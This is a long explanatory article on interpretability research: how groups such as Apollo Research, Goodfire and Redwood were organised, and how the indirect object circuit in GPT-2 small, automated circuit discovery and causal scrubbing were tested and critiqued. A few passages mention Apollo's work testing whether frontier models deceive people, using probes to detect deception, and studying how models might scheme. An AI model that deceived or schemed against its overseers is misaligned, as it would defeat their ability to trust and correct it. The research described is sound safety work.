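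Transluce, which had about twice as many people as Timaeus in 2025, is organised around tools instead of a theory. A nonprofit that builds tools has to plan for maintenance after publication, since users expect errors to be fixed and the software to keep working with new models. Permanent staff can do this more easily than fellows who leave after a few months. Outside users also provide a check that Redwood's library lacked in 2022, when its users were mostly the people who had built it and the newcomers they trained.

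### From Apollo Research to Goodfire

Apollo Research began in 2023 with two technical programmes. One tested whether frontier models would deceive people, and the other studied model internals in the hope of detecting deception. In a recruitment post from that period, Apollo named Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun as the leaders of its interpretability work, with advice from co-founder Lee Sharkey. The group grew, and the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues lists six authors affiliated with Apollo.

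Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes the group's three projects at the end of 2024. The most ambitious was a new method for splitting a model's weights into simple parts, each responsible for one mechanism. Another used probes to detect deception, and early results suggested that the probes could serve as one safeguard among several but weren't reliable enough alone. The third was a proposal, commissioned by a philanthropic donor, for a programme to support the whole field, and the review came out of the preparations for it.

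Apollo's leaders observed that most interpretability research followed directions that frontier labs were also pursuing. They argued that an organisation outside the labs should develop new methods and look for flaws in existing ones, and they hoped Apollo would become that organisation. They were looking for a large funder. Apollo had enough money for about nine months, and its leaders spent much of their time fundraising. They described its salaries as uncompetitive.

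A few months later Apollo decided to concentrate on its tests of model behaviour. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sharkey told the host, Nathan Labenz, that everyone agreed the decision was right for Apollo, but that it left his team "a bit in the lurch". He, Braun and Bushnaq moved to Goodfire to continue their work. Sharkey already knew the company well, having introduced two of its founders, Eric Ho and Tom McGrath, to each other. He agreed with Labenz that Goodfire's $50 million for staff and computing had made the move more attractive, and that private money could let the research grow further than philanthropy had.

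Not everyone else in the group followed. Stefan Heimersheim went to FAR.AI, left in February 2026 and now works at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's staff page *Stefan Heimersheim*. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a team to build safety products. Its research now focuses on how future models might come to scheme, or secretly pursue aims of their own (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*).

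The researchers kept publishing their work on splitting weights after they moved from Apollo to Goodfire. Sharkey's forum page, *Lee Sharkey*, lists a first version of the method in January 2025, when he was still at Apollo; an improved version from Goodfire that June; and an application to language models in May 2026. Goodfire could also afford to keep the researchers, since it later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire's *Our Series B*). Apollo's leaders had wanted this research to be based somewhere independent of the frontier labs. Goodfire is a separate company, but Anthropic has invested in it.

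The researchers' move from Apollo to Goodfire is the closest thing to a test of one research agenda under two structures, but it is a poor test. At Goodfire they had more money and the lessons of their earlier attempt, so better results there wouldn't show that a company suits such work better than a nonprofit. Nobody has run the same agenda in two kinds of organisation at the same time. The other cases differ in subject, staff and period as well as structure, so they can show how an arrangement worked but not whether another would have worked better.

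### Computing power and access to models

The table compares four of these cases by what the researchers had to work with.

| Case | People | Time available | Publication | Computing paid for by | Models studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's team | Up to 15 researchers, including those on other projects | About 18 months | Few papers, some forum posts, much unpublished | General grants | GPT-2 small and smaller models |
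| REMIX | 30–50 planned | One month or more | Internal review first | Redwood | Mainly GPT-2 small |
| MATS, 2026 | 120 fellows in the summer cohort | 10–12 weeks, longer for some | Papers, forum posts and code | MATS, at $8,000 a month per fellow in autumn | Varies by project |
| Weight-splitting project | Three who moved to Goodfire | Since 2024 | Papers and forum posts | Apollo's grants and contracts, then Goodfire's investors | Toy models, later language models |

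The computing power a project needs depends on the method as well as the size of the model. GPT-2 small, with about 124 million weights, is tiny by current standards, yet Greenblatt's calculations took a lot of computing power even on models with only two to four layers. The first version of Sharkey's method had a similar problem. Each part it found contained as many numbers as the whole network, so splitting a model of 124 million weights into 1,000 parts would have meant storing 124 billion numbers.

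The improved version works on one weight matrix (a table of weights) at a time and describes each part by two lists of numbers. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a table of the original size. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the two lists take 2,000 numbers, compared with a million for a full copy. A better method can therefore help a small team more than a larger grant would.

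MATS's allowance is generous compared with what Redwood's early experiments required. If a powerful processor costs a round $2 an hour to rent, $8,000 pays for 4,000 hours, enough to run five processors all month. That is plenty for studying small and medium-sized models whose weights are public, but far too little for training a model like those the frontier labs sell.

AI agents may now reduce the programming that small teams have to do, which took up much of Redwood's time. At the end of 2024, Apollo Research reported early success in using language models to build and run its behavioural tests faster. Shlegeris edited Redwood's podcast with video-editing software that he wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He says he has always been tempted to write his own programs instead of learning existing ones, and that agents have made this "not totally impractical". Neither example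 involves interpretability research, so they don't show how much faster an interpretability team can work with agents.

Outside researchers can't get the weights of closed models through more money or faster programming. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, but researchers can run that kind of test without the weights, by giving a model tasks and reading its output. In the same months, Apollo's interpretability team was developing its new method on toy models.

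Groups that study training need intermediate versions of a model as well as the finished weights. Timaeus, for example, has to compare versions saved at many points during training to see when a structure forms. It can train small models itself and keep every version, but for larger ones it depends on developers to publish the intermediate versions.

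## The indirect object experiment and the search for circuits

In Redwood's best-known interpretability experiment, researchers tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. The model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. All five authors, including Shlegeris, were affiliated with Redwood.

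The researchers called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They chose it because it makes sense as language and a simple procedure solves it: list the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one left. They made their test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

The experiment's main measure was the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score, or logit, for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure leaves out every other word, and the right name's average probability was only 49%.

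The researchers also needed sentences without the information that solves the task, so they filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

The researchers started at the output and worked back, looking at each stage for heads that acted directly on a part of the model they had already identified. Simple ablation can't find these heads, because a change to one head spreads through all the later ones. The researchers therefore introduced path patching, which blocks the indirect routes. It measures the direct effect of one head (the sender) on a later part of the model (the receiver):

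1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the matching three-name sentence, and store all the activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output replaced by its output from the three-name sentence. Hold every other head at its stored IOI output, and let the neuron blocks recompute.
3. Record the receiver's value in this run. It can differ from normal only because of what the sender passed on without the help of other heads.
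4. Run the IOI sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with the unaltered model's, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The first receiver was the running sum at the last word, from which the model calculates its scores. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on it, and patching any of three late heads lowered the logit difference sharply. These three gave most of their weight to "Mary", and the researchers named them name movers. A separate test checked whether these heads copy names in general. The input name was among a name mover's five top-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

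An attention head calculates separately where to take information from and what to take. The researchers next made the name movers' "where" calculation the receiver and found four heads that steer it away from "John". They then traced the information those four heads pass on, step by step, back to the early layers. The table shows the seven classes of heads they found.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Role |
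|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Detect the repetition through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last word | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
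| Name mover | 3 | The last word | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last word | Lower the score of the name they find |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last word | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the name "John" and the position where "John" first appeared. To separate them, the researchers took these heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the other name. The results roughly fit a sum:

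logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and "name" is 0 when the signal carries an unrelated name. When both are reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The researchers measured −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Position has more than twice the weight of the name, so these heads mainly pass on a location.

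Two classes of heads are not part of the simple procedure of discarding the repeated name. The negative heads make the right answer less likely, and the researchers guessed that they limit the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident. The researchers found the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

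### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept its heads and replaced every other head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. This method, called mean ablation, removes what varies between sentences, such as the particular names, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next. They then applied three criteria.

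Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the full model. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, and either is enough to give the right answer. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. The researcher can detect the omission by removing that sub-circuit from the model, which will still answer correctly using the other one. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly whenever researchers remove the same heads from both.

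The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between circuit and model. The researchers then built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, and reached gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, so the researchers couldn't tell what the circuit was missing.

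Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least after some other heads are removed. All 26 heads passed, some only narrowly. Restoring one of the induction heads raised the logit difference from 0.97 to 2.12, while two of the backup heads each raised it from 0.41 to 0.45.

A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. The researchers left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, leaving 13. This circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. But it did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, because it had no backup heads to take over from the name movers. Both circuits did about equally badly on the subsets built to widen the gap between circuit and model.

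The researchers also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

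Later researchers often use a simpler completeness test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures how much of the behaviour survives after the whole circuit is removed. If the circuit is perfect, none does. In the IOI case, this would test only one of the 67 million subsets. The subsets that exposed the largest gaps in Redwood's circuit contained only some of its heads, so the simpler test would have missed them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which examines how models learn to add one to every sum, keeps the stricter definition.

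### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching. Arthur Conmy had worked on the IOI circuit, and Redwood's REMIX programme supported the new project.

ACDC treats the model as a graph, with components as points and the connections between them as edges. It starts at the output and takes each edge in turn, replacing the activation passed along it with the corresponding one from an altered prompt, such as a three-name sentence. It then measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones. If replacing the edge increases that distance by less than a threshold set by the researcher, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit.

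The researchers tested ACDC on behaviours that people had already explained. In one of these, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for this task. All 68 belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. But the ACDC researchers' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found about a quarter of them.

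On the IOI task, one ACDC run took eight minutes and kept nine heads, all among Redwood's 26, but missed the negative heads. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative heads, along with several heads that Redwood had not listed. The algorithm may have included those heads by mistake, or Redwood's researchers may have missed them. Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-made circuits they checked ACDC against probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

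Despite this weakness, the IOI task has become a standard test for such algorithms. It is one of four tasks in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with a public leaderboard, according to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). The benchmark combines measurements of faithfulness at many circuit sizes, so doing well at one favourable size isn't enough. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that researchers in a competition based on MIB did especially well by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects.

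The circuit is now too well known for some tests of AI agents, because an agent that appears to rediscover it may be repeating what it learned in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads but credits the discovery to Anthropic.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the faithfulness of Redwood's circuit with small changes to the method and found that the 87% figure depended heavily on how Redwood had done the ablation.

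| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from one three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ignore the word positions specified in the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Test on sentences that name John first instead of Mary | Higher |
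| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Redwood had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions, so the version that replaces connections at those positions matches its claim best. The median score for that version was well over 100%.

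The order of averaging can greatly change the score. In an invented example, the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.25 gives a score of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Redwood used the first method. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide many sentences on which the circuit and the model behave differently.

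The choice of ablation helps define the task. To answer "Mary", the model has to predict that a name comes next and then choose the right one. Setting activations to zero destroys the information for both steps, so a circuit passes the test only if it includes the components for both. Mean ablation over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. The two methods therefore test different claims, and neither is wrong.

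This also explains a failure of ACDC on two tiny models that researchers had built from known programs. ACDC did poorly when it swapped in activations from another input, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. Miller and colleagues traced the difference to the answer key, which included connections that carry only the positions of words. Positions are the same in every input, so swapping these activations changes nothing and ACDC deletes the connections. With an answer key that matched the ablation, ACDC and two other algorithms got perfect scores.

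The choice of comparison sentences also matters. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds that a standard ranking of heads puts one of the four induction heads second when the comparison uses Redwood's three-name sentences, but would leave all four out of the top 26 with another common kind of altered prompt.

Even the relative size of two circuits can depend on the required faithfulness score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. The two models' IOI circuits were the same size at 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary model needed a much larger circuit than the other to get close to 100%.

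### What the original circuit missed

The IOI circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes poorly. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in fewer than 1% of ordinary IOI sentences, so these errors barely affect an average score. According to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), an IOI circuit found by ACDC agreed with the model on only 9.3% of its errors. Giving errors half the weight during the search raised this to 37.0%. In another experiment, adding 63 combinations of head and word position raised agreement from 14.2% to 75.1%. Much of what causes the model's errors thus seems to lie outside the circuits that explain its correct answers. This is a serious gap for safety research, since developers often most want to understand rare failures.

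Researchers have also revised the account of the backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to compensate for missing parts because training randomly switched some of them off. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new switches on when a head is removed. They varied the strength of an earlier component's signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component then followed a straight line:

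contribution = own + γ × λ

A component with an own value of 0.2 and a γ of −0.5 normally contributes −0.3, which counts against the answer. If a researcher neutralises the earlier signal, the component contributes 0.2 and seems to compensate for the loss, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

Seven of the ten IOI heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such a line, all with a negative γ. This fits Redwood's 2022 observation that one of the two negative heads began to support the right answer after the name movers were removed. The other three heads didn't fit the line, and most of the evidence comes from a true-or-false task in four larger models, so the explanation may not cover every backup head.

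### The same task in other models

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, asked whether models that do the task equally well use the same heads. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in which name repeats, and moved the outputs of chosen heads at the last word from one sentence to the other. If the model switched to the other sentence's answer, those heads carried the answer. In GPT-2 small, it took three heads to switch the answer more than 90% of the time. Five models with the same design, which differed from one another only in the random seed used in training, needed two each. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. These counts are consistent with Redwood's 26 heads because the test covers only the last step and not the heads that detect the repetition.

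Models may still have more in common than is apparent from their lists of heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares three sizes of GPT-2 with LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, the researchers found a small set of directions in the activations that they could use to reverse the answer, both at the second "John" and at the last word, where Redwood's heads also act. In five of the six models, removing the smallest such set at one position left most of the ability intact, while removing it at both brought performance close to chance. In GPT-2 small, removing the set at the second "John" was enough. The model Redwood studied may therefore have less redundancy than larger ones.

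A circuit from a larger model may also fit only the sentences used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.96 on the original kind of IOI sentence, where 1 means that it matches the full model. On other versions of the task, it scored 0.93 for passive sentences but only 0.67 for sentences with three people. A researcher who tested only the original kind would have thought the circuit nearly perfect.

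### Ruling out other explanations

Redwood's experiment is good evidence that these heads can do most of this task on these sentences, given one kind of ablation. It is much harder to establish that nothing else takes part. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues measured how many interventions each kind of claim requires. A researcher needs only one example to show that some small set of heads is enough, and this took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that no smaller set would do means ruling out every candidate, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs.

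Such a search is hopeless for circuits as large as Redwood's, because GPT-2 small has more than 10²⁸ possible sets of 26 heads. The experiment also covered only attention heads. When the researchers knocked out every neuron block after the first, the model favoured the wrong name, so the heads depend on calculations that the circuit doesn't explain.

Another problem is that Redwood picked a behaviour with a known, simple solution, which may have made it easier to explain than most, as Shlegeris suspected. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same criteria to a broader skill, learning how to label new items from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept only about 60% of the model's margin between right and wrong labels. The researchers had to expand it to 189 heads to close the gap, and the larger circuit then did better than the model itself.

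## Causal scrubbing and the incomplete explanations it exposed

The 87% score for the indirect object circuit depended on choices researchers made by hand, such as what to replace and with which activations. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a test that left fewer choices open. A researcher writes down an explanation in a fixed format. Software then works out which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, swaps all of them at once, and measures how much worse the model performs.

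In an earlier draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compare causal scrubbing to property-based testing, in which a computer automatically checks a program against stated rules. They hoped that a similar check on explanations would help researchers move on to larger models.

### Writing an explanation as a graph

Redwood calls an explanation in this format a hypothesis. It has three parts:

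- **The model graph, G.** Each point is a calculation in the model, and each connection carries a result to a later calculation. The graph also includes the calculation of the loss.
- **The interpretation graph, I.** Each point is a quantity that a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- **The mapping, c.** It links each point in I to the point in G that is supposed to represent it.

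The mapping must send each point in I to a different point in G, and every connection in I must also exist in G. Anything in G that the mapping leaves out counts as unimportant for the behaviour.

Researchers may rewrite G before the test, as long as it still gives the same output for every input. For example, they can split the model's running sum into one term per attention head. They can also split an activation into the value they predict and a remainder, then test whether the remainder matters.

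Redwood's introductory example is a model that takes three numbers and has four parts, A, B, C and D. Under the proposed explanation, A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, D reports whether at least one check succeeded, and C doesn't matter.

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number above 3, so a researcher may replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4). The researcher may not make the same swap for B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not, but may make it for D, which should output "true" in both cases. C's activation may come from any input. The second and third numbers shouldn't affect A, so the researcher may change those too.

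The mapping doesn't specify how an activation encodes "greater than 3". The test only checks whether inputs with the same value in I are interchangeable in G, so any encoding that makes them interchangeable will pass.

### Swapping everything at once

The software makes as many of these swaps as the explanation permits, working backwards from the output. A single run on the example might go as follows, with invented inputs after the first two:

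1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "true".
2. For D, draw an input that should give D the same value, say (8, 0, 4).
3. On (8, 0, 4), A's check should succeed and B's should fail. For A, draw another input on which its check succeeds, say (4, 1, 9). For B, draw one on which its check fails, say (2, 3, 6). For C, draw any input.
4. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from a random input. For B, keep the 3 in second place and replace the rest.
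5. Run A, B and C on these inputs, pass their activations to D, and compare the result with "true".

By the end, the calculation may contain no numbers from the reference input. If the explanation is right, the model should still answer correctly, because every swap has preserved what matters for the answer. The software repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and averages the loss.

The procedure treats every path through the explanation separately, so a part that feeds into several later parts may receive a different input for each. One of Redwood's tests combined up to 51 inputs to produce a single answer. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

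### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Redwood tests whether a part of the model is unimportant in the sense that its activations carry no information about the current input that the behaviour depends on. This is a weaker claim than saying the model never uses the activations at all, which is rarely true, since filling almost any part with enormous numbers would wreck the model. Resampling ablation fits the weaker claim closely because the replacement has the properties that the part's activations usually have, and the swap breaks only their connection with the current input.

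Ablating an activation by setting it to zero or to its average does more than remove the information it carries. Suppose a part of the model outputs 1 half the time and −1 the other half. Its average is 0, which later layers have never received from it, so their response is hard to predict. If the 0 happens to push the model's estimates upwards, ablation will seem to do harm on data where the estimates were already too high and to help where they were too low. Neither result shows whether the part carries useful information.

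Redwood also describes a model that normally uses parts M1 and M2 but switches to a backup, M3, when M2 outputs zero. If a researcher sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over and M2 appears useless. If the researcher instead replaces M2's output with its activation on another input, M3 does not take over, and the model does worse because it relies on the wrong information. The backup heads in the indirect object experiment caused a similar problem when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

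### The bracket checker

Redwood first tried causal scrubbing on a model its researchers had already studied, a three-layer network with two attention heads per layer. The network classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced, meaning every bracket is matched, or unbalanced. A simple procedure solves this task by checking that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones when counted from right to left.

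The researchers thought that two heads checked the totals, along with whether the sequence began with an opening bracket, and that another head checked the right-to-left condition. They then added claims about where each head got its information. To score each version they used this formula:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − model's loss)

The scrubbed loss is the model's loss after the swaps. The baseline is its loss when the right answers are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means they raised it as much as shuffling does. Scores can fall outside this range.

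| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the unaltered model | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| What the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus the sources of the two counting heads | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus the source of the right-to-left head | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None: answers shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

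The scores fall as the explanation becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more swaps and any error in it can lower the score. These effects roughly add up here, as the two partial explanations have losses of 0.53 and 0.68 and the combined one has a loss of 1.22. Redwood concluded that its account was reasonable but subtly wrong in several ways.

The test also helped improve the explanation. The first version, in which the two counting heads checked only the totals, scored 88%. Adding the check for an opening bracket at the start raised the score to 93%. But the researchers acknowledged that they could not have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing.

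### How an explanation can score 72% and do worse than guessing

Only 26% of the sequences in the test were balanced. A program that never looked at the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have this average loss:

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

That is less than half the loss of 1.22 under the full explanation. On Redwood's scale, such a program would recover about 87% of the loss, more than the explanations that scored 84% and 72% and almost as much as the one that scored 88%.

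The baseline of 4.30 is responsible, because almost any explanation looks good next to it. The bracket checker is extremely confident, so its loss is very large whenever its answer doesn't match. Shuffling the right answers makes 39% of its answers wrong, at an average loss of about 11 each, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of less than one in 50,000. If the scale began at 0.573 instead, the four explanations in the table would score 48%, 8%, −19% and −113%.

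Those lower scores can mislead too. Under the full explanation, the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The swaps preserved some information but left the model confident when it was wrong. The bracket researchers made a similar defence and expected a simple correction for overconfidence to bring the loss well below that of constant guessing. They accepted that they should have reported the comparison originally. One colleague replied that, without a very extensive justification, outsiders had no reason to care about a score worse than that of constant guessing.

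### Induction heads

Redwood's other demonstration used a language model with two layers of attention heads and no neuron blocks. Some heads in the second layer were induction heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the piece that followed it last time and raises the score of "ley".

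In the standard account, two heads work together. A head in the first layer records at "ley" that "urs" came just before. At the later "urs", the induction head finds the position with that record and copies "ley" from it. It finds the position by comparing a query, which represents the information needed at the current position, with keys, which represent the information available at earlier positions. The value is the information the head copies.

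*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion to Redwood's main post, tests the explanations of each of these three separately and then together. The researchers used text ending in words for which induction often helps. Running the induction heads on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each explanation's score measures how much of this 0.053 increase it avoided.

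| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include the average behaviour of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Compare the last three words or word pieces, not just one | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describe three of those heads by a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
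| Add exceptions for punctuation and some short words | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account looks tolerable when each part is tested separately but recovers only 35% when all the swaps happen together. This is the main practical argument for scrubbing a whole explanation at once. Shlegeris later concluded that Redwood couldn't have managed with a simpler method, because none would give one number for the whole explanation.

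The repairs made the account more accurate but much harder to state. One repair concerned first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current word. The researchers at first left these heads unchanged, which gave a score of 91% but explained little about the heads. When they instead treated the heads as attending only to the current word, the score fell to 86%. The companion post doesn't present even the final version as fully specific or understandable.

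When Redwood described the experiment to some of the Anthropic researchers behind the standard account and asked them to guess the score, they guessed roughly 35%. They evidently knew that their short description left a lot out, but readers of their work might not have known this.

These percentages aren't comparable with those for the bracket checker because they are measured against a stricter baseline. A score of 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, and 86% to about 0.167, so the standard account and its repaired version differ in loss by less than 0.03. With shuffled answers as the baseline, both would probably have scored close to 100%, which would have hidden the gaps in the standard account.

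### The indirect object circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who had helped find the indirect object circuit, applied causal scrubbing to it while working at Redwood. He kept the paths in the circuit and fed every other path activations from sentences that used the same template but different names. He measured the logit difference, as in the original experiment, instead of the loss.

In the more lenient test, he left all the neuron blocks alone, since the original study had not tried to explain them. The circuit kept 50% of the model's logit difference. In the stricter test, he preserved only direct interactions between the circuit's heads and a limited set of paths through the neuron blocks, and the figure fell to 22%. The comparable score in the original experiment was 87%.

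Variengien gives two reasons for the gap. First, replacing activations with ones from other sentences did more damage here than replacing them with averages. Second, the original test restricted only heads, so a name mover could receive the correct output of an induction head by a route outside the circuit. Causal scrubbing restricts paths, which blocks such routes.

The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien used 100 sentences, so the averages are uncertain by only about six points, and the drop from 87% is too large to be chance. He suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms in the model. He still thought the circuit was among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but he also thought many other paths mattered and had no short description.

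Some months after publication, Shlegeris wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that the induction and bracket explanations got "numbers like 20% and 50%". The published figures are 35% and 72%, or higher for the repaired and less specific versions. His numbers are much closer to Variengien's 22% and 50%, so he may have been thinking of the indirect object circuit. Different scales could also explain his numbers. The least specific bracket explanation scores 48% when measured against base-rate guessing, and the induction scores fall when the test covers all words instead of a favourable selection. He gave no calculation for his numbers.

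In the same comment, Shlegeris admitted that he had been wrong to think he knew what the percentages meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. He couldn't tell whether explanations with the scores Redwood was getting were good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful.

### False explanations that pass

Some false explanations also score well. Outside researchers, using Redwood's software, studied this on small artificial programs whose workings they knew exactly.

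Their first result was encouraging. They built a program that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested 24 explanations, one for each possible order of the digits. The correct explanation had a loss of zero, compared with about 68 for shuffled answers, and the loss generally rose as an explanation got more of the order wrong. Explanations that differed only in the order of two digits added in the same step had the same loss, as they should.

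They then found a false explanation that the test couldn't reject. Each input is two binary digits, and the right answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first digit, so it is wrong half the time. The false explanation is that it returns the second digit. Under this explanation, causal scrubbing may swap any two inputs with the same second digit, such as 01 and 11.

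| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Error before swaps | Average error after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The swaps make the model worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so its average error stays at 0.5. This model does no better than shuffled answers, so the formula for loss recovered would divide by zero. But the changes in error can also cancel out in a model that has learned something. Suppose a model adds up a list of numbers ending in 1 or −1 and always gets a total 2 too high, and the explanation being tested is that it ignores the last number, which is false. Swapping a final 1 for a −1 removes the error, and swapping a −1 for a 1 doubles it to 4. The average error remains 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers, so the false explanation scores 100%.

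Scores for individual inputs reveal both errors. The swaps change the error on each of the four binary inputs but leave the average unchanged. The outside researchers recommended checking these scores, and Redwood staff told them they had started doing so. Researchers could also compare the scrubbed model's answers directly with the original model's. Redwood had preferred average loss because part of a model's behaviour may be noise, and a test that compared every answer would require researchers to explain the noise too.

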